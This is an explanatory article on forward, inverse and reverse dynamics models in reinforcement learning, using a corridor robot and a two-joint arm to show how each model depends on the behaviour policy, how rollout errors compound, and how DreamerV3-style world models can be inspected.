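# Forward and Inverse Dynamics Models in Reinforcement Learning, and How They Make an Agent's World Model Inspectable

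## What forward and inverse dynamics models predict

A dynamics model learns how an agent's actions change its environment. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, uses two main kinds. A forward model takes the current situation and an action, and predicts the next situation. An inverse model takes two successive situations and infers the action that led from the first to the second. Both models produce explicit predictions, so people can read these to learn what an agent expects of its surroundings and compare those expectations with what actually happens.

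Much of this work goes by the looser name "world models". Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 400 works in *Agentic World Modeling* and found that the term's meaning varies by field. In computer vision it often means a generator of video or 3D scenes, while in reinforcement learning it means learned knowledge of how states follow one another. They treat forward prediction, from a state and an action to the next state, as the core of the idea. It is also useful to define a world model more broadly as whatever an agent has learned about how its environment changes, even if that knowledge shows only in the agent's choices, because some agents have no separate component for prediction.

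### States, actions and policies

A robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at each end. At each step, the robot moves left, stays, or moves right. Moves always succeed, except that a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. The agent is the robot's control program, and the environment is the corridor, including the robot's body.

A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to predict, given the action, what comes next. For the corridor, the cell number is enough. For a thrown ball, the state must include velocity as well as position, since the ball may be rising or falling through the same point. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise treats the state as a sufficient summary of everything in the past that matters for later decisions. This is called the Markov property, which means that once the present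 state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction.

Agents often have to rely on observations, meaning sensor output such as camera images, which may reveal only part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of an agent in a maze. An image of a door could come from many places in the maze, and each may call for a different action. Agents handle this by remembering earlier observations, and many use an encoder network to compress what they have received into an internal code called a latent state. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the true state belongs to the environment while the agent constructs the code, and that the two need not match one to one.

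A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can specify one action for each state or give each action a probability, such as 0.3 for left, 0.1 for stay and 0.6 for right. A transition is one step of experience, made up of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. Dynamics models learn from large stores of transitions, and the policy used to choose the actions in them is called the behaviour policy. Those actions may have come from a person with a joystick, an earlier version of the agent, or a mixture of several programs.

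### Three ways to complete a transition

A recorded transition consists of the state before (s), the action (a) and the state after (s'). Predicting each part from the other two is a different problem. The notation p(x|y) means the probability of x given y.

A forward model, p(s'|s,a), predicts the next state from the current state and action. For cell 4 and "right", it gives cell 5 with probability 1. When the outcome is partly random, it spreads the probability over several next states. In a small environment, the model can be a table of counts. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for each probability as the number of times s' followed action a in state s, divided by the number of times a was taken in s. Camera images have far too many possible values for a table, so forward models for them use neural networks instead.

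An inverse model predicts the action from the states before and after it, p(a|s,s'). For a move from cell 4 to cell 5, it predicts "right". Engineers also use "inverse dynamics" for the equation that gives the joint torques needed for a desired motion. Hutter and Hansen (2022) warn in *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models* against confusing inverse models with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards rather than actions.

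A reverse model, p(s|s',a), predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action. For example, a step "right" that ended in cell 3 must have begun in cell 2. Reverse and inverse models are easy to confuse because both work back from an outcome, but an inverse model predicts the action rather than the earlier state. Moerland and colleagues use "backward" or "reverse" differently, for a model that predicts both the earlier state and the action from the later state alone. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) trains the form p(s|s',a), so it needs an extra policy to choose the actions when it generates imaginary experience backwards in time.

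None of these models is a policy. An inverse model outputs an action, as a policy does, but it takes the next state as an input, and that state doesn't exist yet when a policy has to produce its action.

Reward models and value functions instead predict rewards. Suppose cell 5 holds a charger and the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends there. A reward model predicts the reward for a single step. Moerland and colleagues note that the reward is technically part of a full model of the environment, but is usually easier to learn than the rest because it is a single number. A value function predicts the total reward from a state onwards under a particular policy, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount of 0.9 per step, cell 3 has a value of 9 for a robot that always moves right, because the robot earns nothing on the first step, then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on.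 For a robot that always moves left, the same cell has a value of 0. The corridor is the same in both cases, so the value function alone is not enough to determine its layout.

| | Receives | Returns | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | state | action | cell 4: right, with probability 0.6 |
| Forward model | state and action | next state | cell 4, right: cell 5 |
| Inverse model | state and next state | action | cell 4 to cell 5: right |
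| Reverse model | next state and action | previous state | right, ending in cell 3: cell 2 |
| Reward model | state and action | reward for that step | cell 4, right: 1 |
| Value function | state, for a fixed policy | total future reward | cell 3, always moving right: 9 |

### Why the inverse model depends on who acted

How probable is it that an agent in state s takes action a and lands in s'? There are two ways to work this out, which Zhu sets side by side. Write b(a|s) for the behaviour policy. Then

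b(a|s) × p(s'|s,a) = p(s'|s) × p(a|s,s')

The left side starts with the action, as the behaviour policy chooses it, and multiplies by the forward model. The right side starts with the next state, whatever the action was, and multiplies by the inverse model. Now divide both sides by p(s'|s). That term is the chance of reaching s' by any route, so it equals the sum of b(a'|s) × p(s'|s,a') over every available action a'. The result is Bayes' rule applied to actions:

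p(a|s,s') = b(a|s) × p(s'|s,a) / Σ b(a'|s) × p(s'|s,a')

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) calls the inverse model a behaviour posterior for this reason. The inverse model starts from how often the behaviour policy picks each action and reweights those frequencies by how well each action accounts for the outcome. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same identity and includes the behaviour policy in the symbol for the inverse model, which is good practice but uncommon.

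To apply the formula at the wall, suppose the robot is in cell 5 and is still there one step later. The action could have been "stay", or "right" with the wall blocking the move, but not "left". Suppose also that the data come from an operator who, in cell 5, chose left, stay and right with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. In a thousand visits, the robot would remain in the cell 700 times on average, and in 600 of those the action would be "right". The correct inverse prediction is therefore "right" with probability 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857.

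A second operator drives the same robot in the same corridor but chooses left, stay and right with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The correct answer is now "right" with probability 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286, so the more probable action changes from "right" to "stay" even though the environment has not changed. The operator's preferences don't affect the answer when only one action could have produced the move. From cell 4 to cell 5, the answer is "right" with certainty, provided the operator ever moved right from there.

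A forward model and a policy together determine the entire process, including the inverse model. Recovering the forward model from an inverse model and a policy is much less reliable. Hutter and Hansen found that, when every transition has some chance of occurring, this is possible only if there are at least as many actions as states and the actions' effects differ enough from one another (formally, the transition matrix has full rank). In the extreme case, the agent has no effect on its environment. If the weather changes in the same way whatever the agent does, the inverse model returns the behaviour policy and contains no information about the weather. Hutter and Hansen consider this partly an advantage, since an inverse model can be far smaller than a forward one when the agent can't influence much of the environment.

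Yu shows that multiplying the inverse model by p(s'|s), a prediction of the next state made without the action, and dividing by the behaviour policy gives the forward prediction for any action in the data. For the first operator and "right" at the wall, this gives 0.7 × 0.857 / 0.6 = 1, the correct forward prediction.

### Inferring an action and proposing one

Inverse models have two uses, and their dependence on the behaviour policy affects each differently. The first is labelling actions that have already happened. For example, if a video shows a robot arm lifting a cup but nobody recorded the motor commands, an inverse model can infer them. Here the prediction should depend on the behaviour policy, because the operator is more likely to have taken an action they favour than one they avoid. This dependence is a problem only when the model was trained on one operator and the video shows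 another.

In the other use, a person or another model specifies a desired next state, and the inverse model proposes an action to reach it. At the wall, the operator's habits don't make the proposal worse, since "stay" and "right" both leave the robot in cell 5. However, a network that must return a single number may average two valid actions into one that doesn't work. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the operator's habits can make the proposal much worse. If the floor is slippery, for example, the robot might have two gaits for moving right from cell 4, a careful step that reaches cell 5 nine times in ten and a hurried step that reaches it twice in ten. If the data contain nine hurried attempts for every careful one, then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of all attempts are hurried steps that reach cell 5, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 are careful steps that reach it. The inverse model therefore gives "hurried"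 a probability of two thirds. This is the correct probability that a past step into cell 5 was hurried, but the hurried step is a poor choice of action because it fails 80% of the time. A forward model ranks the careful step higher because it predicts how likely each gait is to reach cell 5.

The desired state may also be impossible to reach in one action. No single action takes the robot from cell 2 to cell 5, so the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule are both zero. Hutter and Hansen leave the inverse model undefined for such transitions. A neural network trained to classify actions will still output three probabilities that add up to one, and nothing in that output shows that the transition is impossible. Zhu similarly warns that when an agent first predicts a future from video and then looks for actions to match it, some of the predicted transitions may be infeasible.

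In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared how well an inverse model works on recorded and generated images. They trained the model on 9,637 hours of robot data, froze it, and tested it on unseen tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation. When the model received recorded images of the tasks, the actions it recovered succeeded in 57.0% of attempts, compared with 72.3% for a replay of the original actions. When two video-generating models, Cosmos and WAN2.2, supplied the future images instead, single attempts succeeded 0.4% and 0.3% of the time, respectively. The errors in the generated images were mainly at the gripper and where it touched the objects, the part of the image from which a robot's action can be recovered.

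### What the reverse model adds

A reverse model depends on even more than the inverse model does. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, derived its form and found that supplying the action does not free it from the policy. The probability that a step began in state s is proportional to

d(s) × b(a|s) × p(s'|s,a)

where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s. Consider "right, ending in 5". The robot may have moved there from cell 4, or it may have been in cell 5 already and hit the wall. The forward model gives both stories probability 1, so it cannot decide between them.

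The probability that the step began in a particular cell depends on how much time the robot spends there. If the first operator uses the same probabilities in every cell (0.6 for right, 0.3 for left), the robot drifts right, and in the long run it spends twice as much time in each cell as in the cell to its left. The step therefore began in cell 5 with probability 2/3 and in cell 4 with probability 1/3. Under the second operator, the robot drifts left and spends two thirds as much time in cell 5 as in cell 4, so the probability that the step began in cell 5 falls to 0.4. If the operators' action probabilities had varied from cell to cell, the term b(a|s) would have changed these results further.

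### When the forward model describes the environment alone

Under either operator, the forward model predicts that taking "right" in cell 5 leads to cell 5 with probability 1. Of the three models, only the forward model can be independent of who acted, and only if the state is complete.

The condition can fail if the model receives camera pictures instead of cell numbers. Suppose cells 2, 3 and 4 look identical, while cells 1 and 5 each show their own wall. When the robot moves right from one of the middle cells, the right-hand wall comes into view only if the robot was in cell 4, and a forward model that receives only the current picture can't tell whether it was. Under the first operator, cell 4 accounts for 8/14 of the time spent in the three middle cells, so the model should predict the wall with probability 0.57. Under the second operator, it should predict the wall with probability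 0.21. The correct prediction now depends on the behaviour policy because the picture doesn't identify the cell. A model with a memory of earlier pictures could do better, since it could often work out which cell the robot was in.

A prediction learned from records can also differ from what would happen if somebody imposed the action from outside. Yu identifies two causes, and proves for each that two different environments can produce the same records. The first is that the data lack an action. If no operator ever chose "right" in cell 5, the records fit a wall and an open door equally well. The second is that the operator knew something the data omit. Suppose cell 3 is icy on some days and "right" then fails. An operator who sees the ice goes right only on dry days, so a log of cell numbers and actions shows "right" succeeding every time. An agent that relies on this log will be wrong about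 icy days, and more data from the same operator would not correct it.

### What it means to inspect a world model

Inspecting a world model means reading out one of its predictions and checking it against the environment or the agent's later behavior. This check is simple for a forward model, at least in the corridor. We read the model's prediction for cell 5 and the action "right", put the robot in cell 5, and send that command. If builders have made an opening in the wall since training, the robot ends up somewhere the model didn't predict, which shows that the agent's knowledge is out of date for that state and action.

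An inverse model needs a different check, against a log of the commands that the robot carried out, and its output needs more careful reading. The probability of 0.286 for "right" is exactly correct for a solid wall and an operator who seldom pushed against it, so it does not show that the agent is unsure whether the wall is solid. The inverse model does show which actions can be told apart by their results. At the wall, "stay" and "right" both leave the robot in the same cell, so no amount of training will let the model distinguish them from the cell numbers alone.

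A reverse model is useful to people who expected the agent to act differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) use a forward model to predict where the action a person preferred would have led. They then use a reverse model to generate an earlier state from which the agent would have chosen that action. The reverse model's dependence on the policy helps here because states in which the policy rarely picks the action get little weight, but only to the extent that the training data reflect the policy the person wants explained. The generated state may also be one of several possibilities, just as "right, ending in 5" has two possible starting states.

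So an observer who finds the robot in cell 5 has reason to use all three models. The forward model predicts whether another "right" would move the robot. The inverse model predicts whether the robot has just pushed against the wall or rested, and the reverse model predicts whether a "right" that ended in cell 5 also began there. Only the forward model's prediction stays the same when a different operator supplies the data.

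## How forward models are learned and used for planning

A training program adjusts a forward model's parameters to reduce its error in predicting the next state in each recorded transition. An agent can then predict the result of a series of actions by applying the model repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. Researchers call this series of predictions a rollout. Chu and colleagues treat one-step prediction and multi-step simulation as separate levels of capability, since a model that is accurate over one step can be badly wrong over twenty.

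### Collecting transitions and choosing a target

Some agents repeatedly act, store the resulting transitions, and train the model on a sample of them. Others learn from a fixed dataset. Expert recordings cover a narrow range of movements because an expert keeps repeating the same good ones. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, therefore inserted short bursts of random actions into expert runs of simulated walking and running robots before training on them.

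Video without recorded actions is much more plentiful than video with them. Zhu notes that a model trained on it averages over whatever people in the videos did, which limits its use for planning. Recorded actions for a small share of the video can correct much of this problem. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft, on 2,541 hours of recorded play. When they supplied the players' actions for only 100 of those hours, the model gained 85% of the benefit of having actions for all 2,541 hours on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another.

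The designer also has to choose what the model predicts. The most direct target is the full next state, such as all of a robot's joint angles and velocities. Another is the change in state, which the program adds to the current state to get the next one. If a joint turns half a degree per step, a network that returns its input unchanged is off by only half a degree. That can look like a good prediction of the full state, even though the error is as large as the change itself.

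Even with the true state available, the rule a forward model has to learn can be complicated, because it includes when one variable affects another as well as whether it does. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2026) used a physics simulator to calculate how each state variable's next value depends on each variable's current value in eight robot tasks. In four tasks, every variable affected every other at some point, and in the other four, only 5% to 19% of the pairs never interacted. The pattern also changed with contact. More variables depended on one another while a robot finger was pushing an object than while the object spun freely.

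### Why not predict every pixel?

When the agent has only a camera, a forward model can be trained to predict the next image, but a pixel loss gives every pixel equal weight. Suppose a 64 × 64 image contains a white ball that covers 4 pixels of a dark background, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A prediction that omits the ball has a total squared error of about 4. One that includes the ball but makes the other 4,092 pixels too bright by 0.05 has an error of about 10. Training would favour the first prediction, though only the second would help the agent catch the ball. Moving leaves or flickering lights make this worse, because the network uses capacity on details that it cannot predict and the agent does not need.

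Alternatively, a forward model can predict the encoder's latent state instead of the image. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) attributes a well-known version of this idea to Yann LeCun, who proposed predicting abstract representations so that a model doesn't have to reproduce unpredictable noise.

Images are still useful for training the encoder because they provide a detailed signal at every step, while rewards may be rare. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) describes DWELL, an agent that learns from latent predictions. Removing the loss that tied DWELL's latent state to visual features lowered its performance slightly but consistently on two tasks, so predicting the next latent code was not quite enough on its own.

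### Losses and uncertainty

A model that returns a single prediction is usually trained to minimize the squared distance between the predicted and recorded next states, averaged over the data. This works well when each action has one outcome. But on the slippery corridor floor, a careful step right from cell 4 reaches cell 5 nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot in cell 4. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is then 4.9, which doesn't correspond to any cell.

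A model that returns a distribution avoids this problem. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. Over many attempts, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies, here 0.9 for cell 5 and 0.1 for cell 4.

That distribution describes randomness in the environment, which more data will not remove. It does not reliably show where the model lacks data. A single network may make a confident prediction even for an action missing from its data, such as an untried "right" in cell 5. To help find such gaps, the designer can train an ensemble of several networks on the same task, using different starting parameters or different samples of the data, and compare their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats disagreement as a warning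 that the models may be extrapolating beyond their data. Agreement is weaker evidence that the predictions are reliable, since all the networks can learn the same mistake from the same data.

### The parts of DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is a widely used agent whose latent world model has six parts (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). The model's latent state consists of a memory, which carries information from earlier steps, and a code for the current moment.

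| Part | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | previous memory, code and action | new memory |
| Encoder | new memory and current image | code for the current moment |
| Dynamics predictor | new memory only | predicted code |
| Decoder | memory and code | reconstructed image |
| Reward predictor | memory and code | predicted reward |
| Continuation predictor | memory and code | probability that the episode continues |

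Suppose the robot moves right from cell 3 to cell 4, and the camera pictures of the two cells look identical. The sequence model combines the old latent state with the action "right" to produce the new memory. The dynamics predictor uses only this memory to produce a distribution over codes. The encoder computes its own code from the memory and the actual picture, but only the memory can distinguish the two cells. During a rollout there is no new picture, so the agent skips the encoder and uses the predicted code. The sequence model and the dynamics predictor together therefore act as a forward model.

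Training minimises the sum of three losses:

total loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss compares the reconstructed image, reward and continuation with the recorded ones. The other two losses both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the gap between the encoder's distribution over codes and the dynamics predictor's. The dynamics loss moves the predictor towards the encoder. The representation loss moves the encoder towards the predictor, which makes the codes easier to predict. The representation loss has a small weight because an encoder can make prediction trivial by discarding information, in the extreme case by giving every image the same code (known as collapse). For the same reason, training ignores both losses when the gap is below a fixed threshold.

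The decoder lets a person see a predicted state. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues gave the model five images from an unfamiliar video and the full list of actions, then decoded its predictions for the next 45 frames. A viewer can compare these with the real frames one by one. But the policy receives the memory and the code, not the decoded picture, so an object missing from the picture may still be in the latent state.

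The decoder also shapes what the latent state contains. In experiments, preventing the reconstruction loss from influencing the latent state reduced performance much more than doing the same with the reward and value losses. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) removes the decoder's influence by training its model to predict the next internal representation, without learning from reconstructed pixels. It uses a separate decoder for visualisation, which cannot alter the model. The pictures show what this decoder can recover from the latent state, which may be less than the policy uses.

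### Searching over actions and re-planning

One way to use a forward model is to try out actions in it before taking any. In model predictive control, the agent predicts the results of many action sequences, picks the best, carries out only its first action, observes what happened, and searches again. The score of a sequence of H actions is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

where each r is a predicted reward, γ is the discount, and V is a learned estimate of the value of the last predicted state.

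The last term matters when the search is short. In the corridor, a robot in cell 1 needs four moves to reach the charger in cell 5, so every two-step sequence has a predicted reward of 0 and the ranking depends on the value function. Moving right twice leads to cell 3, which has a value of 9 for a robot that keeps moving right, so this sequence scores 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. Staying once and moving right once leads to cell 2, which has a value of 8.1, so this sequence scores 6.56. The robot moves right once, observes that it is in cell 2, and starts a new search.

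An agent with three actions has nine possible sequences of length two but about 3.5 billion of length twenty, so planners sample sequences instead of trying them all. The cross-entropy method, for example, tries a batch, keeps the best, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats. This takes time at every decision. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, Song, Wang and Li (2026) measured 40.8 milliseconds per decision for TD-MPC2, a leading agent of this kind, on a simulated humanoid walking task. Their own agent, which uses a trained policy and no search, took 1.4 milliseconds. A search can also favour sequences whose results the model overestimates.

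### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

The other main way to use a forward model is to do the computation during training. DreamerV3 starts from latent states computed from stored experience. Its policy (the actor) picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. A value function (the critic) estimates the rewards after that point. Training then makes actions more probable if they led to a higher return than the critic estimated. In the real environment, the actor chooses each action directly, without search.

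Some methods differentiate through the model to calculate how a small change in an action would alter the predicted rewards, then adjust the policy accordingly. Song and colleagues point out that this calculation multiplies together one factor for every step of the rollout, so the result can become extremely large or shrink toward zero over long rollouts.

The two uses also differ in what an observer can inspect. Model predictive control uses the model's predictions to choose actions, so an observer can read out the predicted results of both the chosen sequence and the rejected ones. A policy trained on imagined rollouts does not use those predictions when it acts. An observer can still run the model alongside the policy, but its predictions may not explain the policy's actions, because the policy may have learned from an earlier version of the model or may respond to features that the predictions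 do not reveal.

### How errors compound

Suppose a quantity x never changes, so the true rule is x' = x, but the model has learned x' = 1.05x. After one step the prediction is only 5% too high, so the model might seem good. In a rollout, however, each prediction becomes the next input, so the error after n steps is 1.05ⁿ − 1. That is 28% after five steps, 63% after ten, and 165% after twenty.

A general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted and true states after k steps, given the same starting state and the same actions. At the next step, the model adds a new error of at most ε. It also starts from a state that is already wrong by e_k, and one application of the model can stretch that gap by a factor of at most L (the model's Lipschitz constant). So

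e_(k+1) ≤ ε + L e_k

and, since e₀ = 0,

e_k ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

In the example, which starts at x = 1, ε is 0.05 and L is 1.05, so the bound after twenty steps is 1.65. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the bound for environments with random outcomes and showed that it is tight for deterministic linear models like this one.

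If L is below 1, errors shrink as they pass through the model, and the total error never exceeds ε / (1 − L). If L is exactly 1, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. Li and colleagues argue that an L above 1 is normal for robots that touch things, where a tiny difference in position can determine whether a hand hits an object or misses it.

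The bound assumes that ε is the largest one-step error along the true path, while test results are usually averages. It also assumes a fixed list of actions, so it does not cover a policy that reacts to the predicted states and may choose different actions once the rollout drifts.

Song and colleagues prove a second form, which uses the stretching factor of the real environment instead of the model's. In the example that factor is 1, but ε must now cover the one-step error at the states the rollout visits. That error grows from 0.05 to 0.13 as the predicted x increases towards 2.65. This growth would not appear in the recorded transitions, where x is always 1. An inspector who checks a model only on recorded states can therefore underestimate how wrong its rollouts will be.

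Errors in predicted return can grow even faster, because the errors from every step add up. Even when L is 1, their sum grows roughly with the square of the horizon, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies as a major problem in model learning.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to train the model on the long-range predictions it will be used for, by penalising its error many steps ahead. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) uses a model that predicts the state several steps later without feeding its own outputs back in. In the paper's bound on value error over H steps, this reduces the factor multiplying the main model-error term from H(H−1)/2 to H−1, or from 190 to 19 when H is 20. A second term, which shrinks as the dataset grows, has the larger factor for both one-step and multi-step models.

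Li and colleagues applied the idea at much longer horizons. Their model takes a starting state and a sequence of actions, up to 100 during training, and predicts only the final state. On expert-like runs of a simulated humanoid, its squared error 100 steps ahead was 5.8, compared with 49.5 for an earlier model trained on horizons of up to three steps. To test whether the improvement came from the design or the loss, they retrained the earlier model with the long-horizon loss. Its normalised error at 100 steps fell from 0.78 to 0.30, close to the new model's 0.27, which suggests that the loss explains most of the improvement. However, its normalised error at one step rose from 0.14 to 0.34.

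Long-horizon losses have other drawbacks. A model that predicts step by step must pass the training signal back through every step, which takes memory and can make training unstable. A model that predicts the endpoint directly avoids this but doesn't return a path. Li and colleagues can produce a path by predicting the state after one action, then two, then three, but nothing forces these separate predictions to be consistent with each other. This limits inspection, since a person may want to see the robot's predicted path as well as its endpoint. They also tested only the model's predictions, not whether an agent acts better with the model.

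Song and colleagues predicted a few future states at once. Their agent did best with horizons of two and four steps and got worse at five. Predicting the states together kept errors in one prediction from feeding into the next, but distant states were still hard to predict.

Short rollouts give errors fewer steps in which to grow, but they make the agent rely more on the value function. DreamerV3 discounts rewards by only 0.3% per step. If reward arrives at a steady rate, about 95% of the discounted total comes after the sixteenth step, where the critic's estimate replaces the model's predictions.

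Re-planning discards accumulated error by starting each search from a new observation, but it requires repeated computation. With x' = 1.05x and a three-step search, no prediction is more than 16% off, however long the agent runs. When Song and colleagues added a search to their trained policy, the score on a humanoid running task rose from 629 to 865, but the score on the walking task, where the policy was already near its maximum, fell from 954 to 931.

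Designers can also constrain L directly, as Asadi and colleagues did, or make the model more robust to its own errors. Constraining L can make the model too smooth to represent a fall or a collision. Dreamer 4 takes the second approach by adding a little noise to earlier frames when it generates video, so that small flaws in them matter less. Collecting new data also helps, provided the agent can safely act in the real environment. When DWELL's world model was frozen after initial training, the policy soon stopped improving on two puzzle tasks, while the full agent kept improving.

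### Results in 2025 and 2026

*DreamerNav* (2025), a paper on robot navigation, names two leading approaches: TD-MPC2, which is built on search, and DreamerV3, which is built on imagined rollouts. DreamerV3 has the broader published results. With a single set of training settings, it matched or outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a staged curriculum, and it did so in all ten training runs. The experiments used ready-made crafting commands and faster block breaking, which made the game somewhat easier.

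Dreamer 4 attempted a harder version of the task, using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and never playing the real game during training. Its policy could therefore improve on the recorded players only through imagined rollouts. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it obtained an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and a diamond 0.7% of the time. Finding a diamond takes an experienced person about 24,000 actions. The best comparison agent, which imitated the recordings, obtained the pickaxe in 11% of episodes and never found a diamond.

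Forward models also work on physical robots. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) traces the Dreamer line to DayDreamer, which learned directly on a real robot. Song and colleagues used a world model to train a four-legged robot in simulation to stand on its hind legs. The real robot held the posture for 20 seconds in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10 for a method without a world model. Other groups use forward models to improve vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In *Imagine-RL* (2026), for example, a forward model predicts what the robot's camera and torque sensors will register after each short series of actions, and those predictions are used to train a small network that steers the large one.

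A person can also inspect Dreamer 4's model unusually directly, because it runs fast enough to play inside. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap gave a player 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, with the model generating every frame in response to the mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. That earlier model tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. A person notices this error at once, but an average pixel score could hide it. In Dreamer 4, items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause, and the model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so it has no record of anything that left the screen before then.

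## How inverse models are learned when several actions fit

The simplest way to train an inverse model, called direct inverse modelling, is to let a robot act, record the states before and after each action, and train a network to output the action from those two states. Hoffmann (2005), in *Feed-forward networks as internal models*, points out that the outcome, which is the target in forward-model training, becomes the input here, and the action becomes the target. The actions can be random because each one is a correct example for the outcome it produced.

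To use the model for control, a person replaces the recorded next state with a desired one. This goal often describes only part of a state. For example, it may specify the hand's position but not the joint angles, and several sets of angles may work. Kawato (1990), in *Optimization and Learning in Neural Networks*, also notes that training reduces the error in the action rather than in the outcome, so even a long training run may not produce a model that reaches a particular target.

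### Why the average of two correct actions can fail

Consider an arm that moves in a plane and has two links of length 1, with its shoulder at (0, 0). The shoulder angle θ₁ is measured from the horizontal, and the elbow angle θ₂ from the direction of the first link. The hand is then at

x = cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = sin θ₁ + sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Suppose the target is (1.414, 0). Joint angles of (45°, −90°) reach it with the elbow above the line from shoulder to hand, and (−45°, 90°) reach it with the elbow below. The average of the two is (0°, 0°), which straightens the arm and puts the hand at (2, 0), 0.586 past the target.

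A network trained on squared error learns this average. If the data contain both postures equally often, a network that always returns (45°, −90°) has no error on half the records and a squared error of 90² + 180² = 40,500 on the others, for a mean of 20,250. A network that always returns (0°, 0°) has a squared error of 45² + 90² = 10,125 on every record. Training therefore leads to (0°, 0°), even though that posture misses the target and (45°, −90°) reaches it.

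Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, proved the general result. For a given input, the mean squared error is

(network output − mean of the recorded actions)² + variance of the recorded actions

The network cannot change the variance, so its best output is the mean, which depends on the behaviour policy. If three quarters of the records use (45°, −90°), the network returns (22.5°, −45°) and the hand goes to (1.848, 0), which is closer to the target but still not on it.

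Bishop also tested ordinary networks on a simulated arm with links of 0.8 and 0.2, using 1,000 random postures for training. Networks with between 5 and 30 hidden units all performed about equally badly, so making the network larger did not help. The best had a root-mean-square hand error of 0.0578. Errors were largest where the arm could reach a point with its elbow either up or down. At those points, the network straightened the arm.

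Averaging does no harm if every average of valid actions is also valid. Vijayakumar calls such a set of solutions convex in *Learning with Distal Teachers*. Suppose two motors push the same cart and together must supply 10 newtons. They can split the force as (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the average, (5, 5), also works.

The arm example involves only position, a problem engineers call inverse kinematics. The same averaging affects dynamics, where the network must output forces or torques. A motor can swing a hanging pendulum to the top clockwise or anticlockwise, and the average of the two torques is zero, which leaves the pendulum hanging. Kawato gives another example, a joint with two opposing muscles, where infinitely many combinations of tension produce the same movement. If the torque depends only on the difference in tension, averaging these combinations still produces that movement, but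 the network may learn to tense both muscles more than necessary.

### Correcting the action through a forward model

One remedy is to train only on data from a region where the solution is unique. For the two-joint arm, this means discarding every record with a positive elbow angle. Vijayakumar warns that finding such a region is usually very hard, because it requires knowing where the different solutions are.

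In *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, Jordan and Rumelhart (1991) instead proposed learning a model of the system that turns actions into outcomes. They developed this idea into the distal teacher in a longer 1992 paper. The teacher is "distal" because it specifies the outcome, such as a hand position, rather than the joint angles or torques that the controller must produce.

Training has two stages. A forward model first learns to predict the outcome of each action, which is an easier task because each posture puts the hand in only one place. The program then freezes the forward model and connects the inverse model to its input. The inverse model receives a target and proposes an action, and the program measures the error in the outcome. It passes this error back through the forward model to find out how the action should change, then adjusts the inverse model accordingly.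 If z is the outcome, z* the target and a the action, the gradient for the action is

(∂z/∂a)ᵀ (z − z*)

The forward model supplies ∂z/∂a, the change in outcome for a small change in each part of the action.

Suppose the inverse model proposes (30°, −60°) for the target at (1.414, 0). The hand lands at (1.732, 0), 0.318 too far out. At this posture, x changes by 0.5 per radian of elbow angle and does not change with the shoulder angle, so the gradient is 0.318 × 0.5 = 0.159 for the elbow and 0 for the shoulder. Training makes the elbow angle more negative, which bends the arm further. This also lowers the hand, which later steps correct by raising the shoulder. If the inverse model had started from (−30°, 60°), the same calculation would have led it to the other posture. The inverse model therefore learns one of the two solutions, not their average, and its starting point determines which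 one.

The straight arm, at (0°, 0°), is an exception. Small changes in either joint move the hand up or down but not inwards, so the gradient is zero even though the hand misses the target by 0.586. Training tends to move away from this point because any slight bend, with the shoulder turned to compensate, brings the hand closer.

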